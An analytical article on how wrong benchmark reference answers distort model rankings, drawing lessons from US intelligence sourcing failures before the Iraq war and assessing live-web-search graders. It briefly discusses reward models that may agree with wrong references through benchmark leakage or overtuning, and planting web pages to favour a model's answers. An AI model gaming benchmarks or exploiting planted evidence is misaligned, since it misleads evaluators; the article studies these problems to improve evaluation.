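Careful human checks after filtering can limit label errors. To make ImageNet-A, people selected clear images of single objects from photographs that a classifier had got wrong. When one annotator relabelled a sample without seeing the models' answers, 10% of the labels were wrong, a rate no higher than ImageNet's.

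A filter can also change the comparison between models even when every reference is correct, because it removes questions that particular models answer well. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify hard questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower. DeepSeek R1 gained 1.4 points and overtook Claude Opus 4. Being related to a filtering model can't fully explain these changes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is related to Gemini 2.0 Flash and its score rose slightly.

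### Do wrong references affect all models equally?

GPT-5 Mini wrote the reference answers for the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. The paper relies partly on the argument that errors in these answers should "affect all models equally" and leave the ranking intact, because it claims to measure how models compare, not how often they are correct.

The same wrong references change every model's score equally only if m − a is the same for every model. Otherwise, two models stay in the right order as long as the true gap between them is larger than *e* times the difference in their values of m − a. For models A and B above, that difference is 1.2, so with 3% of references wrong, the ranking reverses if B's true lead is less than 3.6 points.

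ERI marks answers from 1 to 5, and GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31. Suppose GPT-5 shares the errors in the wrong references and its marks on those questions are two points too high, while Claude's are two points too low. Wrong references on about 4% of the questions would then account for GPT-5's whole lead.

There is no evidence that this happened, but ERI's checks could easily have missed it. One check looked for questions on which small models outscored leading ones, a possible sign that the small models were repeating an invented reference answer that the leading ones corrected. Fewer than 0.1% of questions fitted this pattern. The check can't detect cases where GPT-5 repeats a mistake made by GPT-5 Mini, its smaller relative.

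*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that having the same developer was associated with an increase of only 0.02 to 0.07 in the rate at which two models agreed on a wrong answer. If 5% of references were wrong, a difference of 0.07 in *m* would change the gap between two models by 0.35 percentage points, before counting any difference in *a*. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, which would tend to favour the leading models as a group. ERI's argument is therefore reasonable for large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 2.96, but much weaker for the order of the top three.

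### Rankings before and after correction

The largest changes come from tests where models translate English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark, corrected 48 and retested 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

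SFT CodeS-15B had gained credit by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Its score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections, and on two of the questions it lost, it had made the same error as the original answer, which wrongly counted duplicates. Nearly half of the questions needed correcting, far more than anyone has found in SimpleQA. There were only 100 questions, so a handful can move a system several places in the ranking, and some of the changes came from rewording questions.

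Correcting Humanity's Last Exam left the seven models in the same order, except that it separated two that had tied. Zhai and colleagues changed a large part of that benchmark too, but the models' values of m − a were all between about −0.3 and −0.4, so their scores rose by similar amounts. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8.

A score can also stay nearly the same when the grades of many individual answers change. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, another set of images that a classifier had misclassified, and accepted only labels for objects that people had found in the picture. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of its original failures became successes, and 13% of its original successes became failures because the old labels named objects that weren't there. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out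 because *m* and *a* were close. The overall ranking changed little, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

Wrong reference answers can strongly favour some models even when the ranking on the whole benchmark is stable. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compares 34 image classifiers on ImageNet. Removing the wrong labels left their ranking unchanged on one measure of accuracy. On only the images whose labels could be corrected, the original and corrected labels produced drastically different rankings.

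Wrong references alone can't explain a lead larger than 2*e*. On AA-Omniscience, the scoring rule doubles this limit to 4*e*. Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on that benchmark in November 2026. If 1% of the references were wrong, they could change that gap by up to four points. The actual change would probably be much smaller, because two models from the same developer are likely to have similar values of *m* and *a*.

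### What tuning against such a benchmark rewards

Developers can also use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 3% of its reference answers are wrong. On those questions, a new version gives the true answer 60% of the time, up from 10%, and repeats the wrong reference 30% of the time, down from 80%. These changes raise its true accuracy by 1.5 points but lower its score by the same amount. A developer that keeps whichever version scores higher would reject the better one, unless the new version had also improved enough on other questions.

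Training directly on questions with wrong reference answers would have a stronger effect, because the model would be rewarded each time it gave the wrong answer. It might also learn a more general habit, such as choosing the answer found on most websites over the one in a primary source.

A model earns no point just for explaining that sources disagree. Haas and colleagues' grading rules require a response that mentions several possible answers to commit to one. Suppose the reference date for the Marrow Point lighthouse is 1928. A model that reports both 1928 and the 1934 date in the keeper's log gets no credit if it doesn't choose one, and is marked wrong if it chooses 1934.

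Wrong references can also make a model's justified confidence look like overconfidence. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. A developer who tuned a model to reduce this error on the original questions could have trained it to report less confidence in correct answers.

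Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, may be a real case. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested how often such models agreed with reference answers that its method had flagged as wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of them, and its peers with 38%. If each question had two options, a model that rejected the wrong reference would be choosing the right answer, so m − a would be 0.56 for the Skywork model and −0.24 for its peers. With 5% of references wrong, that difference would add four points to the Skywork model's lead over its peers.

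The pattern appeared only on benchmarks for judging which response is better, not on factual multiple-choice questions. Land and Bikel consider test-set leakage and excessive tuning to particular benchmarks plausible explanations, but couldn't tell which was right because the training data isn't public. They also found that later benchmarks contained errors copied from the mathematics set GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A model that learns a wrong answer from one benchmark can therefore gain points for it on another that seems independent.

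## How intelligence analysts check whether reports share a source

Intelligence analysts seldom witness the events they write about, so they rely on informants, intercepted messages and other countries' spy services. When three reports agree, analysts have to find out whether they come from three witnesses or all repeat one person's account. Benchmark builders have much the same problem when three web pages give the same answer.

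Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, US agencies twice made serious mistakes in checking whether reports shared a source. Official investigators later established who had which report and when in both cases.

### The Niger uranium documents

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The CIA noted at the time that no other source supported this. By early 2002 the same service had sent two more reports, one of which contained what it presented as the exact text of an agreement to sell 500 tons a year.

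The exact text impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. State Department analysts still doubted the story because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium mines and because the alleged sale, about a sixth of the country's annual production, would have been hard to hide.

The foreign service's reports were based on forged documents that the CIA hadn't seen. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. These papers matched the earlier reports but didn't corroborate them, because the reports had come from the same documents.

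By then the story also seemed to have support from other governments. In September 2002 the British government said it had intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and President George W. Bush cited the British in his State of the Union address the following January. Listeners couldn't tell whether the British had a separate source, though Britain has maintained that it did. A week after the address, US officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, that they had two streams of reporting on the matter but couldn't confirm either.

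The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* (2005) reports that a French service repeatedly warned the CIA in 2001 and 2002 that there was no evidence for the claim. The newspaper relied on interviews with a retired French counterintelligence chief and a former CIA official, so the account is partly the French service's own version of events. Still, the French were unusually well placed to know about Niger's uranium.

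The IAEA recognised the forgeries almost as soon as it received copies. One document dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday. The documents also cited an outdated law. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The CIA then withdrew all three reports. In June it concluded that the remaining evidence was too weak to show that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

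Analysts had two good chances to check the origin of the story. The first came in February 2002, when they could infer from the exact text of an agreement that somebody had a copy. The CIA went back to the foreign service, which offered nothing new but still considered its source reliable. The service might have refused to hand over the document, but analysts would then at least have known that they were relying on something they couldn't examine.

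The second chance came when CIA officers in Rome received the papers, but they didn't keep copies or send them to headquarters, and the agency's analysts obtained them only months later. *Niger Conclusions*, part of the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, criticises this. It also finds that when CIA and DIA analysts finally had the documents, they didn't read them carefully enough to notice the obvious problems.

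One separate piece of evidence came from Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA sent to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no sale, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Most analysts thought this made the original reports more credible, while those at the State Department thought it supported their doubts. The conversation was some evidence that Iraq was interested in buying uranium, but not that Niger had agreed to sell it.

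A benchmark builder can easily make the same mistake with two independent pages. In the Marrow Point example, a newspaper report of the harbour board's 1928 vote is a good source for the vote, but it doesn't confirm that the lighthouse changed to electric light that year.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed its notes to the DIA, but wouldn't let American officers interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 reports of what he had said.

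In October 2002, US agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the part about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, of which there were four:

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA judged in 2004 that he had made his story up |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | Contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
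| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | Also proved problematic; the details are secret |

Counting reports by source would have taken an afternoon. It would have shown that nearly all the evidence came from one man, Curveball, whom no American analyst had questioned, and that the DIA had already rejected one of the other three sources. The count wouldn't have proved that Curveball was lying, but it would have made "high confidence" hard to defend.

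Instead, people inside the CIA assumed that colleagues had other sources. A senior officer who heard in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator didn't think it mattered much, for the same reason. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN on 5 February 2003. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that the CIA's data for this claim came mainly from Curveball and reached the agency only indirectly. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports an official commission's finding that he also affected assessments on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge.

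The CIA had some apparent confirmation of his account. Several countries' services had met in 2001 and judged its core reliable, but they were all assessing one man's story. American contractors found that the equipment he described would work, which meant the story was possible. Other evidence confirmed that some buildings were where he said they were. As one CIA officer objected, this showed only that he had been there, and he could have learned some of the rest from public sources.

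After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components similar to those he had described. In May 2003 the CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. They seemed to confirm Curveball's account, but he had helped to authenticate them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

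### What a second source adds

A short calculation shows why a report's origin matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 90% of the time says it is true. The source is nine times as likely to say this if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.90.

If a second, equally good source independently confirms the claim, the odds rise ninefold again to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. But if the second source copied the first, it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 0.90.

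Usually nobody knows whether the second source copied the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did. If the claim is true, the second source agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the claim is false, it agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. The odds rise from 9:1 to about 15.5:1, a probability of 0.94.

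For any probability of copying *c*, the second source multiplies the odds by:

(c + (1 − c) × 0.9) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Probability that the claim is true | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.962 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0.940 | 6.0% |
| 75% | 0.919 | 8.1% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 10.0% |

Even a 10% chance of copying nearly doubles the risk that the claim is false. Copies add no evidence, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.90 even if ten further pages all copied the first one. Someone who mistook ten agreeing pages for independent sources would calculate odds of more than three billion to one in the claim's favor.

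The calculation assumes a claim is either true or false, so two wrong sources must agree. But a year can be wrong in many ways. If an independent source's errors are spread evenly over ten wrong years, it has only a 1% chance of repeating the first source's error. Agreement between two independent sources then raises the probability to about 0.999. With a 50% chance of copying, however, the result is 0.944, hardly higher than in the true-or-false case. An exact match on an obscure date is therefore strong evidence only after someone has ruled out copying.

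Two intelligence services could also make the same error without copying or even speaking to each other. If each bought the same forged documents, both would be wrong for the same reason, and for this calculation they would be no better than a source and its copy.

If two pages are each 90% reliable, SimpleQA's two-domain rule may therefore reduce the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to about 1%, or leave it at 10%, depending on whether the pages share a source. The rule doesn't require anyone to check this.

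### Tracing a claim to its first collector

The basic method is to trace each report back to the person who first obtained the information. If the trails of two reports meet, analysts count all the reports that came from that point as one source. The reputation of the agency that passed on a report doesn't make the original informant any more reliable.

Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires US analysts to cite "the most original source" that has the information in a usable form. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it with the current version in 2015.

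For a reference answer, the builder should follow the citations for the fact from each source to the next until reaching a primary source or a dead end. At Marrow Point, a newspaper may cite Wikipedia, which cites the tourism site, which cites nothing. However many pages repeat 1928, they count as one source. The only source for 1934 is the keeper's log, which leads back to the keeper.

The builder will often be unable to trace a claim to its source. If two pages give the same year and neither says where it came from, the builder should treat copying as a real possibility and use a middle row of the table above. Statistical comparison of the pages' shared mistakes can sometimes reduce the uncertainty, but it is worth emailing the people who wrote them first.

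### Rating the source and the claim separately

The Admiralty code is a grading system that began in British naval intelligence and spread to NATO and many police forces. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
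| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Grading the source and the report separately is better than giving one combined grade, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. For sources, an F means that nobody knows enough to judge their reliability, so it isn't a worse grade than an E. F would have been an accurate grade for Curveball in 2002.

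US agencies instead called him "credible" in their October 2002 assessment. They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy. A grade such as F3 would have made clear which they meant.

Copied reports can still mislead analysts who use the code. A report earns a 1 when other sources confirm it, so an analyst who mistakes a copy for confirmation will give the highest grade to a claim with one source. Analysts can also easily give the letter grade to the wrong source in the chain. In the Casio watch case, most people would give the BBC an A or B, but the wrong year probably came from an anonymous Wikipedia editor, who deserves an F.

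A builder grading the lighthouse pages might give the log an A because the keeper was there. Its date of 1934 may look doubtful at first (A4) because three websites give 1928. Once the builder discovers that all three depend on the tourism site, most of the reason for doubt disappears and A2 seems fair. The letter should stay the same because the log hasn't changed.

The two Iraq cases suggest that people don't apply such grades consistently. CIA and DIA analysts considered the first Niger report "possible", whereas State Department analysts considered it "highly suspect". The CIA also graded the value of its own reports on a five-step scale from unsatisfactory to outstanding, and rated Wilson's report "good". A deputy head of the responsible division later described these grades as very subjective.

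In December 2002 two CIA officials argued heatedly about Curveball. An analyst defended his reports because they were detailed, technically accurate and, in her view, corroborated. An officer who dealt with the foreign service objected that nobody had properly checked the man, whose story had improved suspiciously over time. The analyst was largely rating the information, and the officer the source. With separate grades, the analyst could have given the information a 2 without hiding the officer's F for the source.

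These are individual disagreements, so they don't show how often raters agree in general. A benchmark builder can measure that by having two people grade the same 100 pages without seeing each other's grades, then comparing the results. If the two often differ by more than one step, the builder needs clearer definitions or should stop relying on the grades.

### Describing the sources

A grade sums up a lot of information, so under US rules analysts should also describe the source in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, lists what they may need to mention, including the source's access, motivation, expertise and possible bias, and the age of the information. Analysts must also distinguish what a source reported from their own assumptions and conclusions.

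Directive 206 also strongly encourages analysts to include a statement about the sources as a whole, explaining which matter most to the main judgments and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". For the mobile laboratories, an honest statement would have said that almost everything came from one man whom the analysts hadn't met, but the people deciding on the war received no such statement.

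A builder who has traced a benchmark's answers could write a similar statement. With invented numbers, it might read, "Of 1,000 answers, 620 depend on Wikipedia alone, 240 have a second source that we couldn't show to be independent, and 140 come from a primary source." Readers would learn much more from this than from a promise that every answer has two links.

Analysts must also keep a copy of any source that may change or vanish, such as an internet post, for at least a year. The period can be as long as five years for assessments that look further ahead. Benchmark builders should keep their copies for longer than a year, since people are still using SimpleQA two years after its release.

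ODNI added rules for public and commercial sources in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the rules cover how agencies cite AI-powered services. Naming the AI service is useful, but it doesn't identify the earlier sources behind the service's answer.

Directive 203 also separates the probability of an event from an analyst's confidence in the evidence, and it bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. It defines "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. A claim with one good source and a copy of it is therefore very likely (0.90), while a claim with two independent sources is almost certain (0.99). People who mistake the copy for an independent source will use the stronger term for the first claim too.

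Analysts may not always follow such rules. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's probability scale. This is one person's experience, and it concerns probabilities rather than descriptions of sources, but it is a reason to keep forms short for busy annotators.

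### Asking what the source could have known

Analysts use "access" to mean a source's opportunity to know something. Curveball had worked in an Iraqi government office and described the site of the supposed laboratories in detail, which persuaded many people that he had access to the weapons programme.

When analysts reached Iraq in 2003, his former supervisors told them he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began. He had also claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 people, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him.

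Those interviews would have been hard to do before the war, but analysts could have checked Curveball's account against satellite images. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that the images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly used. American analysts set this aside because the rest of his account seemed plausible. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall.

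The equivalent question for a web page is how its author could have learned the fact. The keeper at Marrow Point could see which lamp he was lighting. A travel writer who visited in 2019 could describe the view but must have got the date from someone else, so the date is no more reliable even if every other detail on the page is correct.

A source's access also depends on the question. A company's website is an excellent source for the release date of its product but a poor one for whether the product was the first of its kind, and a single rating for the whole domain doesn't show that difference.

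### Withdrawing false reports

When an agency discovers that a source has lied, it can issue a fabrication notice, which warns about the source, and a recall notice, which withdraws the source's reports. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice for a source linked to the Iraqi National Congress but didn't recall his report on mobile laboratories.

The notice wasn't attached to the report, so readers had to remember that the notice existed and recognise the source. By July, analysts were using the report again, and it reached the October 2002 assessment and then Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but didn't realise that some of the material came from this source.

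Recalling a report doesn't correct the analysis already based on it. The CIA recalled its three Niger reports in April 2003, but according to *Niger Conclusions*, more than a year later neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction of its assessments outside the agency. The DIA has since started reissuing bad reports with a warning attached. ODNI lists a 2020 policy memorandum on revised and recalled intelligence products.

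A benchmark builder who learns that a page is false should withdraw every answer that depends on it, which requires a record of each answer's source. Deleting only the question a user complained about is like issuing a fabrication notice without recalling the reports based on the fabricated source. If the tourism site's history of Marrow Point came from a chatbot, its histories of other lighthouses probably did too.

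The correction then has to reach people who reused the questions. SimpleQA Verified took its questions from SimpleQA, so an error found in one should prompt a check of the other. Published scores also need checking, because a leaderboard that mixes results from before and after a correction compares models on different tests.

### Considering deliberate planting

In March 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller asked the FBI to investigate who had forged the Niger documents, why, and whether the forgeries were part of a disinformation campaign. The Senate committee left these questions to the FBI. Curveball seems to have had a more personal motive. The CIA suspected that he wanted permanent asylum and found no evidence that any organisation was directing him.

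Under Directive 203, analysts should consider possible deception when they assess a source. They can start by asking who would benefit if people believed the claim. For a reference answer, this could be a company that wants an earlier founding date, a town that wants a famous inventor, or a prankster like the student behind the toaster hoax. A published benchmark creates another motive, because anyone who knows the questions can post web pages that support a favoured model's answers.

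Suspecting deception can also mislead analysts. When satellite images showed the wall, CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. After inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years and found none, a CIA memorandum treated this as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden, so the failure to find them no longer counted against the theory that they existed.

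A builder should therefore suspect planting only for reasons that someone can check, such as a sudden group of new pages with identical wording. If the keeper's log contradicts the websites, the mere possibility that someone tampered with the log isn't a reason to prefer the websites. The builder can look for possible signs of tampering, such as different ink or a mismatch with the harbour board's accounts.

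### What is harder on the web

Intelligence reports come with some information about how they reached the analyst, even if agencies hide an informant's name. The CIA knew that all three Niger reports came from the same foreign service. Web pages rarely include this information. A travel site typically has no note that its history section came from Wikipedia or a chatbot, and the author may no longer remember.

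An agency can also send a recall notice to everyone who received a report, but a web page has no list of recipients. Other sites may have copied the page, and a developer may have trained a model on it, long before the owner corrects the date.

A model's output is the hardest to trace because it may not have a single origin. If a chatbot gives 1928 for the lighthouse, it may have learned the date from one page, combined several, or guessed a plausible year for electric light. Asking the chatbot where it learned the date doesn't settle this, because its answer could also be a guess. A chatbot with a search tool can link to a page, but it may have misread the page or relied on something else.

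Tracing can even give false reassurance here. If two writers each ask a different company's chatbot about Marrow Point and both get 1928, an analyst following the usual method would find two separate chains and count two independent sources. But if the two models tend to share errors, the second page adds little more evidence than a copy would. To check pages that may contain model output, a builder needs a source whose author could have known the date without asking a model, such as the keeper's log or a newspaper from 1934.

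Benchmark builders have a large advantage over intelligence analysts, who must assess a threat even when the evidence is poor. If all the sources for a reference answer lead back to the same unsigned page, builders can leave the question out. Doing this often would remove many obscure subjects and make the benchmark easier, so builders should publish the number of questions they drop for this reason alongside the scores.

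## Grading against live web search

When a grader uses live web search, it looks for evidence only after the model has answered, so benchmark builders can't trace the sources in advance as they can with stored reference answers. Builders accept this because a long answer can contain hundreds of facts, and nobody can write reference answers for everything a model might mention.

### From a long answer to a score

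The best-known early grader of this kind is SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It appeared in 2024 with LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe how SAFE works:

1. A model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one fact.
2. It rewrites each statement to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
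3. It drops statements that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It writes a Google query for each remaining statement and collects the results, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the statement.

Bang and colleagues report that SAFE used GPT-3.5 Turbo for these steps. LongFact's score, F1@K, rewards both accuracy and detail. If an answer has *S* supported statements and *N* unsupported ones, and *K* is the number of facts people would want, then:

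precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 80 supported statements, 20 unsupported ones and a *K* of 100, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is the score. If ten of the supported statements are false but appear on web pages, the score should be 0.7.

Newer graders follow similar steps with stronger models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The grader in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, searches the web and opens pages. If the tested agent cited a page for a claim, the grader treats that page as a key source. This is a good way to catch an agent that misread its source, but an agent that copied 1928 from the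 Marrow Point tourism site would also supply the evidence for its own answer.

Even when an answer has no citations, the evidence the grader finds can depend on that answer, because the grader bases its search query on the claim. A search for "Marrow Point lighthouse electric light 1928" may bring up the tourism site, while the same search with 1934 may bring up the keeper's log. The grader could then mark two models correct for giving different years. Grading both against the same stored answer prevents this, even if the stored answer is wrong.

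*PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) adds some protection. The grader can return "inconclusive" when evidence is missing or conflicting. It also attaches a date to each claim, because a claim can be true at one time and false later. For example, a theme park's Madagascar zone may have existed in 2010 and closed by 2024. A model also chooses which websites to trust, and in one example it kept an official Singapore portal and dropped Reddit. That preference is sensible for a theme park, but it could also favour a tourism site's mistaken history of a lighthouse.

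### What agreement with people can establish

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested SAFE on 786 facts from model-written biographies. Three people with full internet access judged each fact, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers also tested FActScore and their own grader, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for anything Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
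|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | Under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's five searches per fact often returned the same results, so they added less evidence than five searches with different results would have. The team also thinks search snippets, the short extracts shown under each result, often lack the context a grader needs.

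This kind of test shows whether a grader's judgments of the evidence match a person's. It's much weaker at finding errors that the web repeats, because the people searched the same web. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), the evidence overlapped even more, since annotators judged claims mainly from search snippets that one of the graders had retrieved. That grader agreed with the annotators more often than another grader did, but the paper cautions that the shared evidence may be the reason.

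Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's web-connected grader agreed with them on 75% of claims from typical ChatGPT conversations, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader had tended to find real errors that the reviewers missed. In *NewsBench*, agreement between experts checking claims about the news was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model judge was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. It rejected some claims that the experts accepted, but about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

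OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new model repeated that error. Users can be wrong too, but a person who knows the subject may notice a mistake that is repeated across the web.

### The same answers, graded a month later

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a score can move when only the web changes. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio to rent, and a model checks the agent's claims against the current versions of the pages the agent cited. The team graded one saved set of outputs three times. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

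Many of these tasks involve prices and availability, which change, so a benchmark about lighthouses should be more stable. The grader also checked only cited pages and ran no new searches, so the test leaves out changes in search rankings. When the team ran three agents again after 30 days and graded the new outputs promptly, scores did not systematically decline, and they still differed more between agents than between runs. Comparing models is therefore reasonable if they answer and are graded at about the same time. Comparing a new model's fresh answers with a rival's month-old ones could have given the new model an advantage of more than seven points.

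Open search results change too, though this doesn't always affect the verdicts. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) repeated a set of Bing searches after one week and after two months. The overlap with the original pages shrank over time, but verdict accuracy didn't change significantly. One would expect this if many pages contain the same information, whether they are independent or copied.

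Individual verdicts can also change while the score stays stable, as they did when Guo rescored models on ImageNet-Hard. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, found the same pattern by tracking each question separately and keeping dated copies of the correct answers.

LiveSearch also calculates its reference answers from professional financial data instead of taking them from web pages. It stores each question as a small program that runs the calculation. Over three consecutive days, the correct answer changed for 70% of the questions, and the programs updated the answers without using a language model to determine what was true. This works well for share prices, but few historical facts are in a database that a program can query.

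### When model-written pages fill the results

Search results may also change because models are writing more of the pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated this with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with human-validated answers. They used Google to find ten web pages for each question. They then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more pages per question by combining material from the originals, and told it to write like a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank highly.

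The team added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, until synthetic pages made up 67% of the pool. In each round, a ranking method picked the top ten pages for each question, and GPT-5-nano answered from them. The ranking method was either BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by matching words, or GPT-5-nano itself.

| Ranking method | Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of the top ten | Correct answers |
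|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 70.2% |

Accuracy didn't meaningfully fall, even when four in five of the top results were synthetic, and it rose slightly with GPT-5-nano as the ranker. This is probably because the synthetic pages were good. The judge found the right answer in 67% of them, compared with 52% of the original pages, some of which may not have answered the question.

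The judge, GPT-5-mini, was from the same family as the model that wrote the pages, ranked them and answered the questions. It compared answers with the ones stored in MS MARCO, so it didn't have to decide what was true, but it could still have made mistakes. The 0% starting point is also uncertain, because models may already have written some of the pages that Google returned.

The main danger this experiment raises for a live-search grader is false corroboration. Like copied intelligence reports, the synthetic pages added no independent evidence, because they came from the same ten originals. A grader that found eight of them agreeing could easily treat a claim from one original page as widely confirmed, though Yu and colleagues didn't test graders this way.

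### Pages written to mislead

In a second condition, Yu and colleagues had a model write pages without using the originals, then replace names and numbers with plausible false ones. The judge still found the right answer in 38% of these pages.

When BM25 did the ranking, false pages took up 24% of the top ten when they made up half the pool, and 19% when they made up two thirds. Accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain part of this small drop. The answering model almost never cited the false pages, so they may have lowered accuracy mainly by pushing useful pages out of the top ten. When GPT-5-nano did the ranking, false pages made up less than 0.1% of the top ten.

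This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that models can recognise false pages. GPT-5-nano may have rejected these because they were poorly written or off topic. The experiment didn't include the harder case of a well-researched page with one wrong date. It also supplied ten ordinary pages alongside the false ones for every question, whereas an obscure subject may have only two or three.

The experiment was a simulation, so it does not show how often people plant such pages or whether those pages have changed any benchmark score.

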